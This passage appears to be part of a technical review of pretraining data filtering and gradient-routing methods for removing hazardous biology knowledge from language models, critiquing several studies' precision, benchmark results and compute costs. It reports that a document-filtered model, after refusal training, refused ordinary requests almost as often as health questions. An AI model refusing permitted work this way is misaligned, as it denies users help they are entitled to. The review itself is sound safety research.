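A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are hazardous. On the team's test documents, the term list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set made from scientific papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% after the team added web pages.

Even the lower figure is too favourable, because precision depends on how common hazardous documents are, and they are much rarer in a real web corpus than in the test sets. According to the published counts, they made up about 43% of the first test set and 36% of the second, so a filter that deleted documents at random would have had those same precisions.

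The classifier's training data give a better idea of the list's precision on the web. To obtain labels, the team had Llama 3.3 70B classify about 75,000 web documents that the term list had flagged. It labelled 8,538 of them (11%) hazardous, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases. If that proportion holds for the whole corpus, about 30 million of the web documents that the strong filter deleted, nearly nine in ten, were harmless. Experts might have labelled some of the documents differently than the model did.

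Another of the team's filters gives a similar figure. It used the classifier in both stages and deleted a document only if the classifier gave some part of it a probability above 50%. This removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the term list alone removed, and 2.02% of the annealing documents. In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 1.05% because they preferred deleting too much to missing something. They released the model trained with the 50% threshold but left it out of their main table of results, although it would have been the best test of how much a more precise filter reduces other capabilities.

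The list catches so much because it includes general biomedical terms. A random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "vertebrate cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly". The strong filter removes any article that mentions two of these, whatever its subject.

Adding the classifier does not prevent all such mistakes. The team published twelve randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed from the annealing data, two from each of six sources. Four of them have no biological content beyond a mention of the pandemic:

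- a news report on oil prices during the spread of the Omicron variant
- an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of COVID-19
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a translation exercise with a sentence about drought monitoring

Because the sample takes equal numbers from large and small sources, it doesn't show how common such mistakes are overall. Most of the deleted annealing documents were scientific papers, typically on biomedicine, public health or virology.

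The deletions therefore affect more than biology. For example, a filtered model might know less about the economic and social history of the pandemic, and MMLU could hardly detect this because it dates from 2020. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

### General ability with and without the filter

The team measured general ability with MMLU and three other tests. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical situations, LAMBADA requires the model to predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag requires it to choose a plausible continuation of a scene. The table gives the published results as percentages. The two columns for hazardous biology show scores on the corrected versions of WMDP.

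| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| List only (strong filter) | List only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
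| List only (weak filter) | List and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
| List and classifier | List only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

All four filters removed a good deal of hazardous knowledge. The models lost 35 to 50% of their above-chance score on the first version of WMDP and 84 to 105% on the second.

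All four filtered models scored lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model. In the order of the table, they lost 1.71, 0.10, 1.01 and 1.76 points, or 8.6%, 0.5%, 5.1% and 8.8% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. Only the two models with list-only filtering in annealing lost more than 1.2 points, the threshold for a significant difference between independent scores.

O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless claim "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their abstract, and they kept the claim in the version that appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The claim agrees better with the four-test average, which fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose with the other three filters. They acknowledge in an appendix that filtering by list alone lowers this average, though by less than one point.

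The average rose mainly because of LAMBADA, on which the filtered models gained up to 7 points. The average of the other three tests changed by between −0.8 and +0.2 points. MMLU alone is a better measure of whether the models lost factual knowledge than the four-test average, because the tests other than MMLU mostly measure common sense and reading.

The claim about "unrelated" capabilities could also hold if the whole loss on MMLU were in biology, but biology is probably too small a part of the test to explain a loss of 1.7 points. Elsewhere in the paper, the team reports MMLU separately for biology and for 53 other subjects, but the column in this table is headed only "MMLU", which probably means the complete test. The four subjects left out of the non-biology score have about 720 questions, or 5% of the total. If the unfiltered model answered half of these correctly and filtering reduced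 it to guessing on all of them, MMLU would fall by about 1.3 points. Even in this extreme case, some of the loss must be in other subjects or be noise.

### How reliable the comparison is

Noise is a serious possibility, because each row of the table appears to represent a single training run. The scores have no error bars, and the team does not report retraining any of the models with a different random start. The results therefore don't show how much two models trained on the same unfiltered data would differ.

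The five models are also not fully independent. The team released one checkpoint per filter from the end of the main pretraining stage, so the two models pretrained with only the list appear to share one run, and the two pretrained with the list and classifier appear to share another. The models in each pair differ only in the last 50 billion tokens, the annealing data. Their LAMBADA scores differ by 6.8 points in one pair and 3.0 in the other, so the score depends strongly on that data.

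MMLU scores follow a similar pattern. Both models with list-only annealing scored about 43.2%, while those with the classifier scored 44.8% and 43.9%. Much of the loss may therefore come from deleting harmless science in the annealing stage, where the data have the highest share of it, and a more precise filter may avoid that loss. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four models, but it fits the term list's known errors.

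A further experiment tested whether the filtered models did badly on WMDP merely because the filter had removed multiple-choice practice material. The team trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens. Scores for hazardous knowledge rose by about two points in both, so lack of practice does not explain the gap between them.

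But the scores that the team reports for the unfiltered model before this extra training don't match the main results. MMLU is 45.70% instead of 44.92%, and LAMBADA is 51.87% instead of 47.08%. The scores of the filtered model are nearly identical in both places. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different checkpoint or different test settings. It matters because it changes the measured cost of the weak filter on MMLU:

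| Comparison | Unfiltered (%) | Weak filter (%) | Loss (points) | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 44.92 | 44.82 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Second set of scores | 45.70 | 44.74 | 1.0 | 5% |
| After extra multiple-choice training | 43.57 | 41.58 | 2.0 | 11% |

The filter shows no loss in the main results, but a loss of one point in the second comparison and two in the third. If the scores are independent, only the two-point loss is significant. With the second set of scores, the unfiltered model's four-test average would be about 57.3, and the weak filter's apparent gain would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.5.

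The same experiment gives another reason to discount the LAMBADA scores. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised them by 9.7 points in the unfiltered model and 7.6 in the filtered one. This training is unlikely to have made the models much better at understanding passages. It may only have changed how they handle the format of the test, and a filter that changes the mix of annealing data could have a similar effect.

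Together, these results are consistent with a loss of between almost zero and about two points on MMLU. They rule out the severe damage that some unlearning methods cause, at least for base models of this size, but they don't establish that filtering leaves other capabilities unharmed.

### Anthropic's experiment

The other team, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), worked at Anthropic with the company's own models and data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared six ways of recognising it.

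In the most expensive method, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, written rules about harmful content and had it judge each document. A cheaper method used a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples. Another compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in weapons content predicted the same document. If the specialised model did much better, the document probably had similar content. The team also tried a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, and a list of names of dangerous agents and materials.

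The classifiers were ranked by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small trained model 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model did most of the filtering.

The test documents for this ranking were artificial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones as answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology, and a version of it without safety training wrote the harmful ones as answers to WMDP questions. Real pretraining documents are more varied, and the ranking did not hold for them. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained without any filter. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit either, so they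 used the small model alone. They read samples of the documents it had flagged and judged them correctly identified, but they do not report a precision for the real corpus.

They then pretrained models on filtered and unfiltered data with equal numbers of documents. They compared several classifier thresholds, which determine how much text the filter removes. At the threshold they selected, 0.939, filtering reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, a 33% loss of above-chance score. They found no significant drop on MMLU as a whole, on its chemistry and biology questions, or on prose, code and mathematics. The mathematics results were noisier than the rest, with filtering lowering the score at some thresholds and raising it at others.

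For prose and code, the team measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and converted it into a score:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering ÷ perplexity without filtering)

A score of 1 means no change in perplexity, and a 1% rise gives 0.99. Perplexity can reveal small losses that four-choice tests miss, because it averages over every token of the test text and has no guessing level near which weak models' scores bunch together.

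The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing on WMDP, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as medium and report the harmless test results relative to the unfiltered model, without the underlying accuracies. If the unfiltered model also scored about 9 points above guessing on MMLU, a drop would have to reach roughly 14% of that margin to be statistically significant, treating the two scores as independent. The filtered model could then have had a larger relative loss than any in the main results of O'Brien and colleagues without showing a significant drop.

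The measured removal is also less certain than it appears. Chen and colleagues give both WMDP scores a margin of ±0.4 points without defining it. For the full set of 3,668 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of about 0.8 points, so their margin probably measures some other kind of variation. A drop of 2.9 points would still be significant with that standard error. If they used only the 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, which would suit their target, the drop would fall just short of significance unless they compared the answers question by question.

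Two of the team's choices may make the filter look better than it is. They selected its classifier using documents written from WMDP and MMLU questions, then judged the filtered models on WMDP and MMLU. They also appear to have picked the threshold after seeing its results on the same tests. When several settings have noisy scores, the one that scores best tends to do slightly worse on new questions. Neither choice suggests that the filter does hidden harm, but a stricter study would have chosen the threshold on one set of questions and reported the results on another.

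### The computing cost of a filter

Filtering adds little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that pretraining one of their models took 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building and running the most elaborate filter, which used the classifier in both stages, took another 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. The weak filter added less, 0.61%, because its classifier read only the flagged part of the annealing data. The estimates leave out the search for listed terms, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation.

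About half of the 0.83% went into generating synthetic text, which a developer needs to do only once. Applying the finished classifier to the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training compute. The filter's share of compute should also be smaller for larger models, because the compute the classifier uses depends on the amount of text. For a model ten times larger trained on the same corpus, the whole filter would add less than 0.1% to the training compute.

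Filtering took more machine time, relative to pretraining, than its share of the computation would suggest. The run occupied 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. That is 18% of the roughly 15,600 hours that pretraining one model took on the same type of processor. The figure is higher than 0.83% because filtering used the processors inefficiently. Even if the run included all the work of building the filter, they averaged less than a twentieth of the speed they reached in training. Better engineering could probably remove most of this extra time, and developers can reuse a filtered corpus for every model they train on it.

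The computing estimates also leave out the work of defining what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues could start from WMDP's existing collections of hazardous and general biology papers. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer filtering a different subject would first need to collect comparable examples or generate them with a language model, as Anthropic did.

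### Costs that paired models do not show

In both projects the filtered model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing some documents with others. Removing documents without replacing them could be worse. Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, which supplied a clean document for every one that the filter removed. A developer with more good text than it can use could do the same. A developer that already trains on all the good text it has would need to add worse text, repeat some of its good text or train for less time.

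The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are closer to that situation, because they were trained twice on part of their corpus. If the deleted documents were of average length, this part was about 9% of the remaining pretraining text. Repeating so little text once probably does little harm. But a developer who filtered several subjects with equally broad term lists would lose much more of the corpus, and neither project tested this.

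Replacing the filtered documents with other text may even mask a loss in one area with a gain in another. A model trained on fewer immunology papers is trained on more of everything else, which could raise its scores on general tests. This may explain some of the filtered models' gains on PIQA and LAMBADA, although noise is just as plausible. Either way, a stable average shows only that gains and losses roughly balance on the chosen tests.

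Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. RMU needs a few hundred training steps, so a developer who dislikes the result can change a setting and try again the same day. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for about 131,000 much larger steps. If a filter deletes too much or too little, the cleanest fix is to correct it and pretrain again, which takes another 15,600 processor-hours for these small models. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of the project's pretraining runs. At the scale of a leading commercial model, few developers could afford to repeat a run because of a badly chosen threshold.

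A developer can test thresholds on small models first, but then has to assume that the best setting for a small model also suits a large one. The developer could also train the finished model further on the text that the filter wrongly deleted. This might work well for ordinary facts, but filtered models are slow to relearn hazardous biology, which is a large part of the method's appeal, and they may be similarly slow to learn the harmless biology that the filter deleted with it.

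Filtering also makes it harder to offer a separate version of the model to approved users such as virologists, because the company would have to pretrain two models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving them access to a database of dual-use documents instead, since a filtered model can still use information that appears in its prompt.

The researchers tested whether the filtered models could use information in the prompt, using 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The models performed well when the prompt contained the abstract with the answer. The researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who could see that abstract, so the test shows that the models can find a fact in a short text. A virologist would often need a model that connects facts from many papers, and a model that has read little virology may be worse at that even when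 the prompt contains the right documents.

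## Finer removal during pretraining: single tokens and detachable modules

The filters in both projects delete whole documents, even when only one paragraph is hazardous. Researchers have since tried two finer methods during pretraining. One removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. The other trains the model on the hazardous text but confines most of the resulting knowledge to a small group of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. In small experiments, filtering by token preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than filtering by document. Using deletable weights slowed general learning by a few per cent in most tests, but it lets a developer give vetted users a model that keeps the knowledge, without a second pretraining run.

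### Why a document is a coarse unit

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how unevenly a subject is spread across the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they trained were too small to show dangerous capabilities. According to their classifier, only about 23% of the documents contain no medical tokens, and 37% are more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% contain some medical tokens, but no more than one-tenth. Some of these traces are probably classifier errors, but others are real, such as the passing mentions of E. coli and salmonella in a document about hydroponic farming.

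A filter that keeps or deletes whole documents will both delete harmless text and miss medical text in such material. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so deleting them discards roughly as much harmless text as medical text. Since 37% of all documents are more than one-tenth medical, at least 19% contain that much medical text but were not flagged. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but would also delete more harmless text.

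Text that escapes removal can matter, because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from the French phrases quoted in a few of them.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering by token requires a label for every token, and nobody could label a large corpus by hand. Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates those activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. With the help of other language models, they picked out 600 medical features. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above average), or if at least one was active and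 a neighbouring token already counted as medical. The second rule is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical on its own.

Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a classifier that needs less compute on them. The classifier builds on a language model of 224 million weights that reads text in both directions, because the words on either side of "virus" can determine whether it belongs to medicine or to computing. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, the larger general-purpose model used in O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

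In ordinary pretraining, every token contributes to the loss that the training algorithm tries to reduce. Token filtering gives each token t a weight wₜ:

training loss = −Σ wₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and wₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text, which keeps it coherent. The model isn't trained to predict "sepsis", but it still reads the word when it predicts the harmless end of the sentence, and it may learn something about sepsis from the words around it. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word and has less context for predicting the harmless words that follow.

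The researchers then compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million weights. They varied the thresholds of both classifiers so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model on each version of the data. They measured each model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token, on medical articles from PubMed and biology preprints from bioRxiv. A good filter raises the loss on medicine without raising the loss on biology. When both methods raised the medical loss by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised the biology loss less. Classifier accuracy doesn't explain this difference, since the document classifier had the higher F1 score at its own task (0.941).

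The test may somewhat favour token filtering over document filtering. Rathi and Radford also used their token labels to clean the test texts, removing tokens outside each text's subject. If this removed the medical tokens from the biology preprints, the biology score leaves out words that could count as either medicine or biology, such as terms that immunology shares with cell biology. The token filter and the test would then use the same definition of medicine, while the document filter learned its definition from another model's labels.

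Medicine is also a much larger target than hazardous biology. The researchers' definition covers clinical practice, human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics, though not epidemiology or psychiatry. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, while the more precise of O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. Filtering out a narrower subject should remove less harmless text, but the boundary would be harder to label because expert virology is more like ordinary virology than medicine is like general web text.

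In multiple-choice tests of models with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in more distant subjects, consistent with the loss measurements. Document filtering caused a problem that such tests don't measure. When Rathi and Radford trained these models to refuse health questions and follow ordinary instructions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

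Models without refusal training tend to answer even when they lack the knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer who filters a subject that the public asks about would therefore also need refusal training. The refusals would probably have to cover the whole subject, because small models trained with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

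### Label errors and the choice of threshold

A filter can only be as selective as its labels. The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share r of its decisions, which gives an error rate of

error = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping one in ten decisions of a classifier with an 11% error rate raises that rate to 19%. The effect on filtering was measured as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the classifier was good, but further errors made little difference when it was already poor.

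A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, but the classifier's errors then cause the model to lose harmless knowledge. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains. In models of up to 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters led to better combinations of low medical and high general ability as the models grew. But at any given size, these filters also made the models worse at predicting non-medical text. Lowering the threshold therefore suits a developer with spare compute. For their main experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which was less aggressive than the one O'Brien and colleagues chose.

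Random errors may also be easier to tolerate than a real classifier's errors, because they spread the missed tokens over every branch of a subject. A real classifier can miss one branch almost entirely, and the documents it lets through would then all teach the model about that branch.

Precise labels mattered less for training the classifier. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token took the label of its document or sentence. Token classifiers trained on these crude labels, and the filters built on them, were only slightly worse than the originals. In another experiment, a small classifier based on a model with 13 million weights supplied the labels. A larger token classifier trained on those labels outperformed the small one, but a large document classifier trained the same way did worse than the small document classifier that had labelled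 its data. A developer with only a collection of hazardous papers and harmless ones, such as those that accompany WMDP, could therefore probably train a usable token filter, though nobody has yet tested this on hazardous biology.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Token filtering still depends on finding the hazardous text. Another approach tolerates more missed text by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns. Pretraining changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. Every token normally produces gradients throughout the network, so knowledge of virology is spread across weights that also serve other subjects. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these gradients depending on the text, so that hazardous text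 mainly changes a designated region of the network that the developer can later delete.

Cloud and colleagues saw routing as an answer to a problem with filtering. General biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, so a filter that removes only weapons material may leave enough for a model to work out the rest. A filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. Routing might isolate a smaller set of capabilities, but they concede that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

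In their largest test, the team used a model of 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on papers from WMDP's biology forget set and by 1.94 on general web text, so it damaged general ability more than the target. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and briefly tried to restore the virology by training on two of the papers. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous papers afterward, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

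The result barely changed when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words. They call the underlying effect absorption. Once training on labelled text has built useful virology features in the designated region, the model uses the same features on unlabelled virology text. Because these features already reduce the prediction error on that text, the other weights have less to learn from it.

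Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed the damage from deletion with a method they call selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads (which carry information between tokens) and a few units in each MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as belonging to the forget domain, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
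- On text labelled benign, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, and only the other weights change.
- On unlabelled text, the whole network makes the prediction and all weights can change.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network has already learned from benign text to work without them, so deleting them should be less disruptive.

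The most realistic test removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned 3.7% of the tokens to biology. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology, and compared this method with two data filters. The weak filter deleted the biology articles. The strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain some biology. All models trained for the same number of steps, and the reported losses are averages over three runs.

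On general topics such as history and geography, both filtered models predicted text better than the unfiltered one, because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects. The model with gradient masking did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, by an amount equivalent to losing 5% of the training compute (6% in the paper's introduction). Filtering therefore preserved general ability better. The 5% loss is also several times the 0.83% that O'Brien and colleagues' most elaborate filter added to pretraining compute.

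Gradient masking did better on subjects close to biology. Its loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental text was between those of the two filters, yet it removed more biology than either. The strict filter has to discard a whole medical article to remove the biology in it, while gradient masking can train on the article and have the reserved weights absorb some of the biology. A developer who would otherwise need a very broad filter might accept a 5% penalty for this advantage.

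Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates missing labels in a simpler experiment. They trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

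The general penalty was larger here than on Wikipedia. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model predicted English about as well as a filtered model that had completed only 80% of its training. Spanish is far easier to separate from English than virology is from immunology, so the method may tolerate fewer missing labels in hazardous science.

### GRAM: one module per subject

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, place small extra modules beside the MLP block in every layer, one for each dual-use subject. The output of a layer's MLP part is then

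h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

In this equation, h_in is the input, E₁ is the ordinary core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Switching a subject off removes its term from the sum in every layer.

The type of text determines which parts of the network are active and which weights change:

| Training text | Active parts | Weights that change |
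|---|---|---|
| General | Core, and sometimes one random module | All active weights |
| Dual-use subject i | Core and module i | Module i always, the core only some of the time |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | All weights |

The "core" includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention heads. A setting called auxiliary spread controls how often dual-use text changes it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, simplifies this by describing the core weights as frozen while the model trains on dual-use text. In the main experiment on dual-use subjects, the probability of updating the core weights was 0.5.

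Roland and colleagues score their models by how well they predict text, using a compute ratio, which is the share of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.94 on general text means that the model predicts it as well as the unfiltered model did 94% of the way through training. A score near 1 is good on text that the model should still handle, while a lower score is better on removed subjects.

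The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, stood in for dual-use subjects, and the other 44 were the core. The models had 26 million weights. The table compares GRAM with filtering, which required a separate model for each combination of topics, and with two methods that train a base model on only the core stories, then train it further on one extra topic.

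| Method | Core stories | Retained extra topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtered base with small adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Filtered base, full copy per topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |

GRAM's core score is two points below filtering's, but the 90% intervals over three runs are ±0.03 and ±0.015, so the two may be equally good. Neither method made the models bad at predicting text about the removed topics. Stories about aliens share most of their vocabulary and grammar with other children's stories, so a model can predict much of an alien story without having seen one.

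The researchers also varied auxiliary spread in GRAM. When dual-use text never changed the core, the score was 0.90 on core stories, 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always changed the core, the scores rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Removal was therefore more complete when dual-use text never changed the core, but the model predicted everything else less well because the core could no longer learn general language from the stories on the extra topics.

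In a second test, closer to the real problem, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus four dual-use subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. On the core text, the filtered models averaged 0.99, and GRAM did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with that module on, and turning modules off removed their subjects about as well as filtering did.

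These results provide little evidence about the hardest part of the problem. The four dual-use subjects totaled 160 million tokens, 1% of the core data, so even deleting all of them would have removed little general text. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed more than 8% of documents. The labels also came from the source of each text, so no classifier had to decide where a subject ended. A paper in the virology collection counted as virology, while a web page on viruses counted as core text.

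A loss in neighbouring subjects would also be hard to detect. The core training data is 83% web pages, 15% code and 1% general scientific papers. If the test text has the same mix, a model could become much worse at immunology or network administration while its core score barely changed. MMLU has the same weakness for single subjects, and Roland and colleagues report no separate score for neighbouring subjects.

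Small differences in these scores also need caution. At 200 million weights, the team trained the ordinary unfiltered model twice, once with training steps that could mix different kinds of text and once with only one kind per step. Relative to the mixed version, the unmixed version scored 0.95 on core text and 0.76 on the dual-use subjects, although the architecture was the same. For GRAM, mixing the text within each step raised the core score from 0.94 to 0.99 and the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. These are single runs, but the effect of mixing was larger than the gap between GRAM and filtering in the story experiment.

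GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. In models of 400 million weights, the team removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model still learned much of the dual-use material and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, against 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's general learning was about 3% lower, with a core score of 0.96 against 0.99 for this incomplete filter. A filter with complete labels scored only 0.92 on core text in this experiment, which the team attributes to losing what models learn about other subjects from dual-use text. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.99 in the larger models, where the dual-use share was also 1%.

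### Letting vetted users keep the knowledge

Detachable modules let a developer remove hazardous knowledge from the public version of a model and keep it for approved users, so virologists and security engineers don't have to lose it. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run with their method produces both versions, before and after the deletion. GRAM allows finer control because its four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so a security engineer could have the cybersecurity module without the virology one.

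Roland and colleagues estimate that GRAM cuts pretraining compute by a factor of five for five versions of a model, one with no dual-use subject and four with one subject each. Filtering would need a separate pretraining run for each version, while GRAM needs one run that uses as much compute as ordinary pretraining. The saving depends on the number of versions. With two versions, GRAM would save half of the pretraining compute, and a developer who plans to offer a single filtered model to everyone would save nothing.

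In the version with 800 million weights, each of the four modules has 49 million, so together they add about a quarter to the storage the model needs. A module that is off takes no part in the computation. A company that publishes its weights could delete the modules first, but approved users would then need another way to get the full version.

A second GRAM setting controls how often a random module is active while the model trains on general text. It affects whether the remaining loss of general ability shows up with modules on or off. In the story experiment with this set to zero, the core score was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. The public would have had a nearly undamaged model, while approved users would have had extra knowledge but weaker general ability. At intermediate settings, both versions scored about 0.93. When a module was always active during training on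 general text, the version without modules fell to 0.79 because the core had come to depend on them.

A developer can also start from a filtered model and train it further for approved users. Roland and colleagues tested this with full copies and with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the base model unchanged. At 800 million weights, the adapters matched GRAM and filtering on general, retained and removed subjects, using the same total compute as one ordinary training run. This approach is simpler than GRAM, and the public version never trains on the hazardous text if all of that text is labeled.

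In the story experiment, however, the adapters left the core score at 0.84, ten points below GRAM's. Training them also used part of the compute budget, which left less for the base model. At 1% dual-use data this reduction is small, but it would grow with larger subjects. The adapters also interfered with each other. When the team switched on all four at once, the model got worse at every kind of text, while GRAM's virology score stayed high with all its modules on. A user who needs several subjects would probably do better with GRAM or with an adapter trained on all of them together.

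Rathi and Radford likewise suggest that a developer could train dual-use content back into a token-filtered model for trusted users. They infer this from an experiment in which filtering that began 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, evidently because the model retained what it had learned early. They did not test the opposite order, in which a model first trains on filtered data and then learns the missing subject. The 800-million-weight experiment with adapters is better evidence that this can work, at least for subjects with about 40 million tokens each. However, Shilov and colleagues cite other studies suggesting that knowledge added after pretraining may be less useful than knowledge present from the start.

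None of these arrangements has been tried in a commercial model. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, has not used it in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation between core and modules would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

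## Losses in adjacent subjects: biology, medicine, chemistry and computer security

The more harmless knowledge of their subjects a model loses along with the hazardous knowledge, the more virologists and security engineers need special access. Unlearning with RMU severely damaged the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge but did little damage to slightly more distant ones. In the three models Li and colleagues tested, it removed 63 to 108% of the above-chance score on MMLU's virology questions, but only 2 to 11% on college biology. The loss was 40 to 64% on computer security, while college computer science showed no clear change.

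Filtering studies report much smaller losses in neighbouring subjects. However, their tests of language models provide little evidence about the nearest subjects, because the researchers either left these out or counted them as part of what they wanted to remove. The most detailed evidence that filtering can preserve neighbouring capabilities comes from protein models, for which a database records the organism each training example came from.

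### Shared facts and shared skills

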